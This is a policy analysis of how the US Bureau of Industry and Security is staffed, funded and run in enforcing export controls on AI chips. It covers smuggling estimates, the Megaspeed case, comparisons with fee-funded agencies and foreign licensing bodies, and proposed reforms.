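Suppose exporters make 2,000 shipments of AI servers a year to countries with a high risk of smuggling, and that 25 officers have time to check 100 of them. (These numbers are made up.) With 65 officers, they could check 260. Alternatively, BIS could keep 25 officers and move another 100 checks to AI servers from less risky goods. The table shows the odds for a smuggler who makes ten shipments, if BIS picks among the 2,000 at random:

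| | 25 officers | 25 officers, better targeting | 65 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments checked | 100 | 200 | 260 |
| Chance of a check on one shipment | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| Chance of at least one check in ten shipments | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Same, if only half of checks expose the smuggling | 22% | 40% | 49% |

The chance of at least one check is one minus the chance of avoiding a check every time. That is about 40 percent with 25 officers (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 75 percent with 65 (1 − 0.87¹⁰).

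More officers would therefore help a good deal against repeat smugglers, but less against someone who makes one large shipment and closes the company. In this example, better targeting achieves most of the same gain without hiring anyone, though BIS could do both.

The real gain would probably be smaller at first, because new officers have to learn the job and the specialists who choose the checks would need to find 2.6 times as many good targets. If BIS added officers abroad but not specialists at home, the officers might spend their extra time on shipments that nobody had good reason to suspect. The 2027 request should help, because it includes 57 positions for developing leads and assisting with prosecutions.

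Officers also need the host government's permission to visit companies. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, although BIS had only a dozen people abroad. Better access probably explains the increase more than staffing does, because pandemic restrictions had ended by then and BIS had begun threatening to restrict companies whose governments blocked its visits.

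### How many chips smugglers move

Smugglers generally have a company outside China buy the chips, hide the real customer behind other companies, and move them on after delivery. Nobody can count these chips directly, so researchers have to rely on evidence such as court cases and news reports of particular deals.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch's later estimate had a somewhat narrower range, but its upper end was still more than five times its lower end.

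Individual cases suggest that the true number is well above the bottom of the first range. CSIS cited reporting by The Information, from before the November 2024 election, that at least eight smuggling networks had each handled deals worth more than $100 million. The Super Micro indictment involves $2.5 billion of servers, or about 8,300 servers and 67,000 chips if a server with eight AI chips sells for roughly $300,000. If prosecutors can prove the whole amount, this one scheme moved several times the think tank's lowest estimate for all smuggling in 2024, though some of the shipments may have come after that year.

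Nobody can work out what share of smuggling BIS catches, because the estimates are so uncertain. A case involving 67,000 chips is a major success if smugglers move 140,000 a year, but a much smaller one if they move 500,000. Prosecution also does not recover servers that have already reached China.

BIS could better estimate the share of buyers who divert chips by choosing some of its checks at random. Its present checks target the most suspicious buyers, so the failure rate is a poor guide to diversion among ordinary buyers. If officers instead visited 200 randomly chosen buyers of AI servers and found servers missing at ten, the best estimate would be that 5 percent of buyers had diverted chips, with a plausible range of about 2 to 8 percent. But officers would spend some of their limited time on buyers that nobody suspects.

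### Kessler's argument for a larger unit

Kessler argues that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" to deter violations. He told Congress that too many companies had treated export penalties as a cost of doing business. BIS has since raised the penalties, but its agents have more cases and leads than they can handle. On this view, violators still have a good chance of escaping punishment because agents don't have time to investigate every case.

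A large fine deters little if the chance of paying it is tiny. The law generally limits a civil penalty to twice the value of the transaction. If a company makes a 30 percent profit on an illegal sale and weighs only that profit against the maximum civil penalty, the sale is worth the risk unless the chance of getting caught is above 15 percent. Criminal fines, prison and damage to the company's reputation all lower that threshold, but BIS cannot raise civil penalties much further without a change in the law. Applied Materials already paid the maximum. To increase deterrence, BIS mostly has to catch more violators, which requires agents and analysts.

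The argument works better for established companies than for smugglers. Cadence and Applied Materials have assets, shareholders and a future in the export business. A shell company in a third country has none of these, and its owners can close it and open another. To deter these owners, BIS must either secure arrests, which depend on foreign police, or cut off their supply quickly.

BIS can cut off a company's supply by adding it to the Entity List, which does not require a conviction or even a charge. Critics say extra agents would not help with these listings, because they depend on leaders being willing to publish them.

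### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data center company based in Singapore with operations in Malaysia. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors* reports that it emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips. US authorities have been investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, and Nvidia has denied that the company has ties to China. No authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules.

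The Commerce and Justice Departments published their own chronology on November 16, 2026, which the law firm DTL summarized in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The table combines it with later and disputed events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after spotting suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales |
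| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| Later in 2025 | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| October 2025 | Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asks Commerce to investigate |
| May 2026 | Commerce receives a classified warning, according to Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat |
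| November 13, 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent complains publicly that Commerce has not listed the company |
| November 23, 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

A shortage of staff may have slowed the early part of the inquiry. At least four months, and possibly more than a year, passed between its opening and the request for Nvidia's records. With more agents, BIS might have requested them sooner, while Megaspeed was still buying openly from Nvidia, but the departments have not said what investigators were doing in the meantime.

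A shortage of staff explains much less of the delay after June 2025. By then BIS had inspected the site, interviewed the chief executive and asked for the sales records. By October the case was public enough for Cotton to write to Commerce. Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) reported that he wrote about suspected shell companies and about reports that officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site. Yet the listing came 17 months after the inspection.

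Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but Commerce had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access to advanced AI chips*. "Commerce has the pen", he told CNBC. Bessent had a reason to blame Lutnick, because the two were in an open dispute. But Singh, in *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens*, also cited a Financial Times report that Commerce had held back the listing.

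In a November 15 letter, Cantwell accused Lutnick of failing to act on the May warning. The National quoted the letter but not the warning, which is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how specific the warning was. Cantwell also asked whether Lutnick had a conflict of interest, because his former firm, which his sons now run, reportedly held a large Nvidia stake when Trump nominated him. A spokesperson for Lutnick declined to comment.

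Commerce's best defense is probably the criminal investigation. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* described reports, cited by Cantwell, that Justice had asked for the case and that Commerce suspended its own administrative investigation in 2025. Prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to avoid alarming a suspect. But BIS agents and police had already visited Megaspeed by then, so the company knew it was under suspicion. Commerce also listed the company in November while the criminal investigation was still open, which suggests the investigation did not rule out a listing.

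According to the same reports, the suspension followed contact between Nvidia's top lawyer and the investigators, with Kessler's apparent permission. Commerce says its agents followed procedure, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

Another possible defense is that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, replied that Megaspeed kept buying chips anyway, and asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Nvidia's "no sell" list also does not bind other suppliers the way the Entity List does. RedState, a partisan site very critical of Lutnick, reported that two people familiar with the case described limited American cooperation when Singapore asked for help tracing servers. That could reflect too few agents or a lack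 of interest in Washington.

President Trump gave a different explanation when he defended Lutnick on November 16. He suggested that Commerce had not listed Megaspeed because it wanted to avoid a serious rift with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". This fits poorly with the Axios report that Trump had approved action three times and that Lutnick and Kessler held it up. In both accounts, the delay came from political leaders and not from a lack of investigators.

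Later events support that view. News of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had drawn attention to the case, and members of both parties demanded explanations. Ten days after Bessent's complaint, Commerce listed all seven companies in one rule, the first additions to the Entity List in more than a year, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters story. BIS had not hired a new team of investigators in that time. The rule cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorized users, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* reported. That risk had been the subject of the inquiry since 2024.

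Even so, a listing would not have addressed all of officials' concerns about Megaspeed. Until the November 2026 rule on remote access, a Chinese company could legally rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia. Some of the $2 billion of chips may never have left the buildings where Nvidia's suppliers delivered them. More inspectors could have confirmed where the chips were, but they could not have treated the rental as a violation.

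BIS's leaders seem to have been more willing to punish past violations than to impose new restrictions that might upset China, so the case does not show that they are unwilling to enforce the rules in general. They imposed the maximum penalty on Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, and indictments and arrests rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. Extra agents would help punish past violations. When it comes to new restrictions, they would mostly add to the evidence on companies that leaders had already decided not to list, such as the more than 100 that officials had reportedly flagged.

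Lutnick has agreed to testify about his department's record before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026). His testimony would be most useful if he said whether BIS investigators recommended listing Megaspeed and, if so, when they first did and who turned them down.

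## How other licensing agencies are staffed and paid for

BIS depends on Congress for its money, but some other licensing agencies charge the people they regulate. If BIS is slow because it lacks money, those agencies should cope better when their workload rises. The closest comparison is the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses exports of weapons and military technology. Companies have paid it fees for decades, but it has had many of the same problems as BIS.

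### The State Department's arms licensing office

| | State's arms licensing office | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | about 26,000 | about 30,500 (2025) |
| Budget | nearly $60 million | $235 million (2026) |
| Fee income | $33.8 million (2023), $67.2 million a year projected | none |
| Processing time | median of 14 days (2003), 26 days (2006) | average of 38 days (2023), 62 days (2025) |

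The State Department's figures on applications, budget and fees come from its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the rule that raised the fees. The two agencies' budgets aren't directly comparable, because BIS also pays for criminal investigators and a supply chain office. Their processing times aren't directly comparable either, because one is an average and the other is a median, and a few very slow cases raise an average but hardly move a median.

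The State Department does not publish a simple count of its license reviewers. Its inspector general's *Inspection of the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs* (2024) put the whole bureau's staff at about 500, including 209 contractors. The bureau also manages military aid and peacekeeping programs, so the licensing staff is only part of that total.

State's licensing work also differs from that of BIS. State decides whether a transfer fits American foreign policy and security, and for some large sales it has to notify Congress and wait for a review period to end, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). The foreign buyers are often governments or their contractors, whereas BIS more often has to judge whether a private company will use a commercial product as declared. Comparing State's office with itself over time is therefore more useful than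 comparing it with BIS.

GAO's *Defense Trade* (2007) found that the office's caseload rose from about 55,000 to 65,000 between fiscal 2003 and 2006, and the median processing time nearly doubled. Most of the delay arose inside the office. About two-thirds of cases never went to another agency or bureau, and their median time rose from 8 days to 19.

The office kept its registration fees during those years, but the State Department set and funded its staffing levels. Higher fee income therefore did not automatically pay for more licensing officers. GAO blamed the delays on poor procedures, difficulty keeping experienced staff and a disappointing electronic filing system. Electronic applications took about as long as similar ones on paper.

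In late 2006, the office cut its open cases by more than 40 percent in three months. It extended working hours, canceled training and moved people from other duties. This is good evidence that extra labor shortens a licensing queue, though some reviews may have been hasty. The gain was also temporary. The queue had peaked at more than 10,000 cases, so a 40 percent cut would have left about 6,000, but by April 2007 it had grown again to about 7,500.

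Officials told GAO that new licensing officers needed an average of 18 months of training and experience before getting authority to sign off on cases. If BIS officers take about as long, an officer hired in mid-2027 would not have that authority until the end of 2028.

### Fees that fell behind

Fee income can fall behind costs, just as an appropriation can. The State Department did not raise its registration fees between 2008 and January 2025. By then the office that collects them expected to need nearly $60 million a year, compared with the $33.8 million it had collected in fiscal 2023. The department warned of "untenable budget deficits" and reduced services if it did nothing.

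State took about eight and a half months to raise its fees, from the proposed rule in April 2024 to the new fees in January 2025. BIS waited about as long for its 2026 budget. But State adopted its full proposed increase, while Congress gave BIS less than half the increase the bureau wanted.

Under the new scale, which Holland & Knight (2024) summarized, a company that doesn't export pays $3,000 a year. One with up to five approvals pays $4,000, and each further approval adds $1,100. A company with 105 approvals would owe $114,000 before any discount.

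Money has not solved the office's hiring problems. In *Volume II Defense Trade Modernization*, the Aerospace Industries Association asked that the office be given special authority to hire experts quickly and power to borrow staff from other agencies. The State Department OIG found that the bureau's staff did not measurably grow between February 2022 and October 2023, although the value of license requests for Ukraine rose from less than $20 million before the war to more than $600 million in fiscal 2022. The OIG attributed this partly to the department's workforce planning.

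Fee income does not guarantee careful reviews either. In 2019 the inspector general found that the office lacked sufficient controls to ensure that applications for permanent exports included all required information, Inside Defense reported.

The office's caseload has fallen by more than half since 2006, partly because the government moved less sensitive military items to BIS. The fees did not transfer with the work. When most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms moved in 2020, the government counted the end of registration fees as a saving for the industry, according to GAO. Three years later, firearms made up 16 percent of BIS's applications.

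### Why BIS cannot charge for licenses

Section 1756 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The ban also covers other requests under the regulations, so BIS can't charge for classifying a product or giving an advisory opinion. The older Export Administration Act contained a similar ban.

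The State Department's authority comes from a different law, the Arms Export Control Act, which requires companies to register and pay a fee. The department says that even this law does not let it charge for each license. Its $1,100 charge depends on the number of approvals but is legally part of the next year's registration fee.

A similar charge of $1,100 per approval would have raised about $28.5 million for BIS in 2025, assuming it approved 85 percent of the 30,500 applications it processed, the same share as in fiscal 2023. That is a modest sum, but it would pay for around 90 engineers at the cost per engineer in BIS's 2027 budget request, a large addition to a licensing unit with 218 positions. The estimate is probably high, because companies would combine applications to pay fewer fees.

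The best argument for fees is that income would grow with the workload. BIS processed 53 percent more applications in 2023 than in 2013 with one extra position in Export Administration. But fee income would fall when BIS processed fewer applications. The drop of about 10,200 in 2025 would have cost it some $9.5 million while its backlog was probably growing. A flat fee would also bring in little from chip cases, which are few and take a lot of expert time.

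Exporters have practical objections to fees. One small manufacturer told State that the new registration fee would take 1 percent of its gross revenue. Another commenter pointed out that companies often apply for a license when a rule is unclear, and that higher charges could discourage them from doing so. That would hurt BIS, which wants companies to ask before they ship a doubtful order. Another objection is that it would be fairer for taxpayers to fund export controls, since the public benefits from them.

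Fees can also distort decisions. The State Department earns $1,100 from an additional approval but nothing from a denial or a returned application. One approval is too small a share of $67 million to influence an officer, but senior managers could notice how a change in policy affects total fees. The department acknowledged that new exemptions from licensing could reduce its collections. BIS removed many license requirements for Australia and Britain in 2024, which would have been harder if it had lost income with each lost application. Congress could avoid the bias towards approval by charging for every application regardless of the result, but the bias towards keeping unnecessary license requirements would remain.

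In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. Lawyers objected that this conflicted with the ban on licensing fees and with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to charge exporters fees that reflect the cost of services they receive, but in 1998 it struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo. A fixed licensing fee would thus be easier to defend under the Constitution than a share of sales.

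In January 2026 the administration instead put a 25 percent tariff on chips such as the H200 when they enter the United States on their way to China. Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, so it does not add to BIS's budget. In April, Lutnick told senators that none of the H200s had yet been sold to China, according to Roll Call.

### Patents and prescription drugs

The Patent and Trademark Office is the usual example of an agency funded by fees. Congress sets its spending each year, and fees from applicants and patent owners normally offset the whole amount. The office has more than 13,000 employees, but in 2025 it had around 800,000 patent applications waiting for a first examination, and applicants typically waited more than a year and a half for one.

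Fee funding also left the patent office exposed to political decisions. Congress diverted hundreds of millions of dollars of patent fees to other uses before a 2011 law restricted the practice. President Trump's hiring freeze of January 2025 applied to agencies regardless of how they were funded, so BIS would have needed an exemption to hire even if it had been funded by fees.

The patent office earns renewal fees only on patents it has granted, which gives it a financial incentive to approve applications. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found in 2013 that after the office came to depend on fees, its approval rates rose more for the kinds of patents that brought in the most money. Export licenses have no renewal fees, so this effect would probably be weaker at BIS.

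The Drug Enforcement Administration's diversion program is closer to export enforcement because it tries to stop legal drugs such as opioids from reaching illegal buyers, much as BIS tries to stop legally sold chips from reaching smugglers. Doctors, pharmacies, distributors and manufacturers must register with the agency, and the law requires their fees to cover the program's full cost, including its investigators. With around two million registrants, the agency can raise hundreds of millions of dollars a year from fairly small fees.

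Yet the Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the Drug Enforcement Administration had been slow to respond to the opioid epidemic. It had set quotas that let manufacturers produce over 400 percent more oxycodone in 2013 than in 2002, a decision that more fee income would not have changed.

BIS has far fewer companies to charge, and no registration system. Registration would give its investigators a list of exporters to compare with shipping records, which might be useful even without the fees. But smugglers would have little reason to register, so honest companies would pay most of the cost of catching them.

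### Whether new agents would pay for themselves

Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that new enforcement agents would bring in "way, way more revenue for the United States of America" than they cost, Roll Call reported. The $152 million request comes to about $524,000 for each of the 290 agents. BIS had about 150 investigators when it wrote its 2026 request, which allows a rough test:

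| Penalties counted | Total | Per investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $16 million | about $107,000 |
| 2025 | $324 million | about $2.2 million |
| 2025 without the two largest cases | $75 million | about $500,000 |

Based on the 2025 total, the new agents would seem to recover about four times their cost. Without two cases, they would fall slightly short of covering it, and based on the 2024 figure they would recover about a fifth. The amount per investigator rose twentyfold in a year while the workload grew far less, so it is weak evidence of how much one more agent would bring in. The existing agents have probably also taken the most lucrative cases already. A typical investigation lasts four to five years, so the government would spend $600 million or more on the new group before it closed a typical case.

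Much of the money would not be available for general spending anyway. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, officials who receive money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury unless another law lets their agency keep it. The 2018 export control act makes no such exception for civil penalties. Criminal fines mostly go to the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for victim compensation and services. Forfeited property generally goes to funds run by the Justice and Treasury Departments, and restitution goes to the crime's victims.

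BIS's civil penalties for fiscal 2025, excluding the one against Cadence, came to less than $13 million. The $252 million settlement with Applied Materials in 2026 would cover the cost of the new agents for more than a year and a half, but BIS cannot count on a settlement that large every year.

Fines don't make the request easier for appropriators to fund, either. Congressional budget rules generally treat fines as federal revenue and don't subtract them from the cost of the agency that imposed them, whereas patent fees do count against the patent office's appropriation. A committee that gives BIS another $152 million must find the money within its overall limit, even if the Treasury later collects twice that amount in fines.

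Letting BIS keep its fines would solve that problem but create others. The bureau would have reason to pursue rich companies with American assets instead of shell companies that can't pay, though the shell companies may be moving more chips. It would also have less reason to carry out inspections and add companies to the Entity List, which prevent violations but earn nothing. Income from fines would also be too unstable to pay salaries, as the jump in penalties in 2025 suggests.

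Many American police departments can keep part of the property they seize. The economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found in 2007 that police responded to this incentive, but that local governments took back much of the gain by cutting police budgets. If BIS could keep the fines it collects, Congress could likewise cut the agency's budget after a year of large fines.

### Reviewers at Defense and State

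More money for BIS, whether from fees or fines, would not pay for license reviews at the other departments. The Defense Technology Security Administration, which has had a budget of roughly $40 million a year, handles these reviews for the Defense Department. It also leads Defense's review of arms exports for State, according to the Congressional Research Service. State authorized $226.8 billion in commercial arms sales in fiscal 2025, 13 percent more than the year before.

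A surge in arms sales could therefore take engineers away from chip applications. The size of the effect depends on how many arms cases State refers. In 2007, State sent about a third of its cases outside the licensing office. The same share of 26,000 cases would be fewer than 9,000 a year, and some of those would go only to other parts of State. BIS applications are probably the larger part of the workload, though one fighter jet agreement may take longer than dozens of routine electronics licenses.

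Congress, industry and foreign governments have also questioned whether Defense can keep up with requests to release military technology to other countries, according to a 2026 GAO report. Those requests belong to a separate process for government arms sales, so these doubts are only indirect evidence about chip licensing. Direct evidence would be the number of BIS applications per Defense reviewer and the share that Defense let pass because its 30-day review period ran out.

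State's review of BIS applications had two problems that could be fixed without more reviewers. Its nonproliferation bureau coordinated the department's position on applications under national security controls and regional stability controls, and the latter include the H200 policy. An economic bureau coordinated the position on applications under crime controls. GAO found that many firearms applications went to both bureaus and that the economic bureau usually deferred to the other. The economic bureau still had to process the files, and it assigned an extra person to them in July 2024. The second problem was that the nonproliferation bureau had no access to the watch list that State's own arms licensing office used to screen buyers.

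In July 2025 the State Department merged its nonproliferation and arms control bureaus. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators that the two had often been at odds and that their functions were now "integrated, aligned, and complementary". He was the under secretary in charge, so he had good reason to present the merger favorably, and he gave no staff numbers or review times for export licenses. The new bureau also negotiates nuclear agreements and screens visa applicants, and the department laid off more than 1,300 people that month, so the reviewers may have less time for chips. But if the merger also ended duplicate reviews, a smaller staff could be handling the same licenses as quickly as before.

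### Britain, Canada and Japan

Britain does not charge for export licenses, yet its targets for processing them are stricter than the American legal limit. Its Export Control Joint Unit, which combines staff from the trade, foreign and defense ministries, aims to finish 70 percent of standard applications within 20 working days and 99 percent within 60. It has missed the 70 percent target in some recent years.

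An agency that only just met both British targets would be faster than BIS was in 2025. Suppose 70 percent of its cases took 20 working days, 29 percent took 60 and the last 1 percent took 120. The average would be about 33 working days, or 46 calendar days, compared with 62 at BIS. In fiscal 2023, BIS was faster than this, with an average of 38 days.

The comparison does not show that BIS is badly run, because the two agencies do different work. The British unit licenses both weapons and dual-use items and must consider whether a buyer might use them to violate human rights or the laws of war. BIS has to enforce worldwide controls on chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Britain also lets companies ship many lower-risk goods under general licenses without a separate application, so the average depends on the mix of cases that remain.

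Canada's service standard for export applications is 10 business days for a list of low-risk countries and 40 for most others. Global Affairs Canada's *Annual Report on Strategic Goods and Technologies* includes a section on this standard. If BIS reported its processing times separately for easy and difficult cases, critics could see whether licenses for sales to allies were slow or a few China cases were raising the average.

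Japan's standard time limit for deciding a license application is 90 days, the same as the overall American limit. In July 2019, during a diplomatic dispute, Japan began requiring individual licenses for three chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Companies feared that each license would take the full 90 days, but the trade ministry approved the first shipment in about five weeks. Officials could decide a sensitive case quickly when their government wanted to show that the controls were not an embargo.

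## Proposed remedies and the diagnoses behind them

People who want to fix BIS disagree about what is wrong with it. Some blame Congress for underfunding it, while others blame its leaders, its licensing staff or the complexity of its rules. Others think no realistic number of officials could track exported chips, and want companies to do more of the checking. Several hold more than one of these views.

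### More money

Calls to enlarge BIS come from both left and right. In his 2024 CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen argued that China can reasonably expect its smugglers to succeed as long as Congress neglects the agency. He asked for skilled staff, agents and data analysis tools, and for more help from the intelligence agencies, which worked extensively on export enforcement during the Cold War. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a case for the 2026 increase while the administration was cutting most agencies. In *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, Dorsey (2025) contrasted BIS's 585 positions with the 2,278 employees of the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, urged Congress to grant the whole $215 million increase for 2027.

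Some of this camp's comparisons are weak. Dorsey noted that BIS processed license applications worth $220.5 billion in fiscal 2023, over 1,000 times its budget. But exports under BIS licenses that year came to only $8.5 billion, and a badly run agency would have had the same ratio. It makes more sense to compare funding with the value of smuggled goods. The servers in the Super Micro indictment alone were worth nearly 12 times the proposed increase.

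Skeptics can reply that BIS should first use the staff it has. RedState argued that before funding 290 more agents, Congress should find out how many current agents guarded Lutnick, for how long, and whether any investigations suffered. BIS also had roughly 200 vacancies last spring. Supporters of the budget can answer that the 2026 money had only just arrived. That is a fair point about hiring, but it does not apply to cases like Megaspeed, where investigators had done much of their work long before leaders acted.

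If a larger budget works, smuggled chips should become more expensive in China relative to the same chips elsewhere, because smugglers charge more when they run more risk. Chinese demand also affects the price, so BIS would also want to see fewer missing servers in random inspections. Higher penalty totals would be much weaker evidence of success.

### Agents or engineers

Supporters of a larger budget disagree on whom BIS should hire. Kessler wants mostly enforcement staff. *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026), an episode of the export compliance podcast Red Flags Rising, noted that his July testimony treated enforcement, rather than new rules or Entity List additions, as the key measure for national security. The argument for hiring enforcement agents is that licensing officers see only the companies that apply for licenses, and smugglers who use shell companies do not apply.

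The argument for hiring engineers and rule writers is that one good rule covers every sale at once. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad, so no number of agents could have stopped them. Kevin Wolf told the 2023 House hearing that BIS needed at least twice its budget. He wanted "dramatically more enforcement resources" but also more data analysts and expertise, Export Compliance Daily reported. The 2027 request would more than double the 2023 budget, but it includes little for licensing or rulemaking.

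Hiring slightly fewer agents would pay for a large increase in technical staff. At the costs in the 2027 request, giving up 20 of the 290 new agents (7 percent) would free about $10.5 million, enough for around 34 engineers. Adding those engineers would enlarge Export Administration's 218 positions by about 16 percent.

BIS could settle much of this dispute by recording how long agents wait for technical staff to determine whether an item needed a license. It should hire engineers next if agents wait for months, or more agents if the determinations come quickly but then sit in an agent's backlog.

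### Opposite complaints about management

At the same 2023 hearing, Nazak Nikakhtar argued that BIS needed a new approach to licensing more than it needed money. She described the agency as "bifurcated" between enforcement officials who took a hard line on security and licensing officials who favored business. If she was right, more licensing officers would mostly speed up approval of sales that BIS should refuse.

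Stephen Coonen, the former Pentagon official, proposed applying a presumption of denial to more items. Officers could then refuse a license without evidence that the buyer would divert the goods. This would take few extra staff, but BIS would also refuse more harmless sales, some of which foreign competitors could make instead.

Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told Bloomberg Law that she blames the present leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". Nikakhtar, by contrast, thought the licensing staff's judgment had too much influence. Both could be right, because they were describing different years and different leaders. Nikakhtar has since praised Kessler, whom she has known for more than a decade, and told TTNews that "massive geopolitical issues" now frame relations with China.

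Recent accounts mostly support Kamlager-Dove, though they come from anonymous sources. *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with BIS who said its leaders had cut staff off from industry and from their counterparts at other agencies. BIS staff reportedly had to route all requests to Nvidia through Kessler after the company's top lawyer called him in 2025. A BIS spokesperson replied that controlling the flow of information is normal in national security work. One former employee told CBS News that Kessler asked for memos with options he could take to "a decision maker", which suggests some delays began above him.

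Kamlager-Dove's remedy would let leaders keep their authority to overrule career staff. For three months, Kessler could let licensing directors approve routine sales to allies without his review, while keeping staffing the same. If waits fell sharply, his review was probably the bottleneck. If they hardly changed, the shortage of officers would seem a better explanation.

Nikakhtar's diagnosis needs a different test. Inspectors could visit random samples of buyers whose purchases BIS licensed in 2023 and in 2025, matched by type of item and country. If closer review caught more sales that would have led to diversion, a smaller share of the 2025 buyers than of the 2023 buyers should have diverted the goods.

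Senator Warren asked Commerce for the necessary facts in her July letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published. She asked how many employees had left BIS, how many it had replaced, whether Kessler personally reviews applications, and how many applications BIS had received and processed. The Commerce Department's inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on November 20.

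Two House bills address management directly. The BIS Licensing Efficiency Act would require license decisions within 90 days, reports to Congress and a federal audit of license reviews, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The audit may be more useful than the deadline, because an overworked agency could meet the deadline by approving sales hastily or returning applications unanswered. The BIS License Administration Enhancement Act would make BIS publish how licensing officers apply the presumption of denial, according to Capitol Releases. That would help outsiders judge whether officers are as lenient as Nikakhtar believed.

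### Fewer or simpler controls

Many exporters think BIS has too much to control. In *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security*, Samuel Hammond (2024), an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that BIS had based its limits on the best chips of 2022 and 2023. As chips improve, more of them exceed the limits, so BIS's work grows even if it writes no new rules. Hammond concluded that BIS needed more money, but his argument also supports the exporters' view, because Congress or BIS could reduce the work by raising the limits.

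BIS could also drop more license requirements for close allies, as it did for Australia and the United Kingdom in 2024. This might save chip specialists little time if, as a person familiar with BIS's operations told TTNews, chips for allies need a license only in special cases, which BIS should probably review. Ending license requirements for rifles would shorten the overall queue but free up few chip engineers.

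A country with easy access to chips could become a route for them to reach China. In her letter, Warren objected to letting the Emirati company G42 receive chips without a license because of reported concerns about diversion. BIS could reduce this risk by replacing licenses with sales reports and inspections, but then it would need more enforcement staff.

Simplifying one rule often complicates another. The November 2026 rule on remote access ended the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, its control on model weights and two license exceptions, according to Holland & Knight. But it also added license requirements for six countries and for data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS replaced a broad rule with a narrower one that takes more investigation to apply.

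A simpler control can also be stricter. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills now heading into the annual defense bill, would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A flat ban needs far less staff time than the H200 policy, which involves certifications, sales caps and laboratory tests. But the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, now requires a license for servicing restricted machines, where an earlier draft banned it. The change is easier on toolmakers but gives BIS more applications.

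Some opponents question whether the controls are worth having, an objection that fully staffing BIS would not address. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under arms export rules. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same danger in chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei would probably have grown anyway, because the Chinese government wants domestic suppliers.

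Experts at CSIS and the University of Georgia take the current rules as given and propose four steps for keeping compliance manageable while BIS concentrates on enforcement and engages less with industry. Powers presented the steps in November 2026. Their concern is reasonable, since confused companies make mistakes that agents then have to investigate. But giving clear guidance takes time from the same specialists who draft rules and review difficult licenses. BIS could save some of that time by publishing answers to the questions companies ask most often.

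The License Administration Enhancement Act would also limit the private letters in which BIS tells a company that it needs a license. According to Congress.wiki's summary of the bill, *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), these letters would expire after 60 days unless BIS converted them. Companies would find more of the law in one place, but BIS would have to draft faster. BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and under the bill that restriction would have lapsed in June without further action.

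Simplification would be a success if applications and inquiries fell and random checks in the newly exempt countries found no more diversion than before. A shorter queue alone would be weak evidence of success, because BIS can always shorten it by requiring fewer licenses.

### Planning, hiring and pay

The cheapest of these reforms is the workforce plan that GAO recommended. BIS could estimate the hours each kind of case takes, compare those estimates a year later with the hours staff spent, and correct the plan. Hammond suggested that Congress also require reports on how well BIS can detect and deter violations, with options for closing any gaps.

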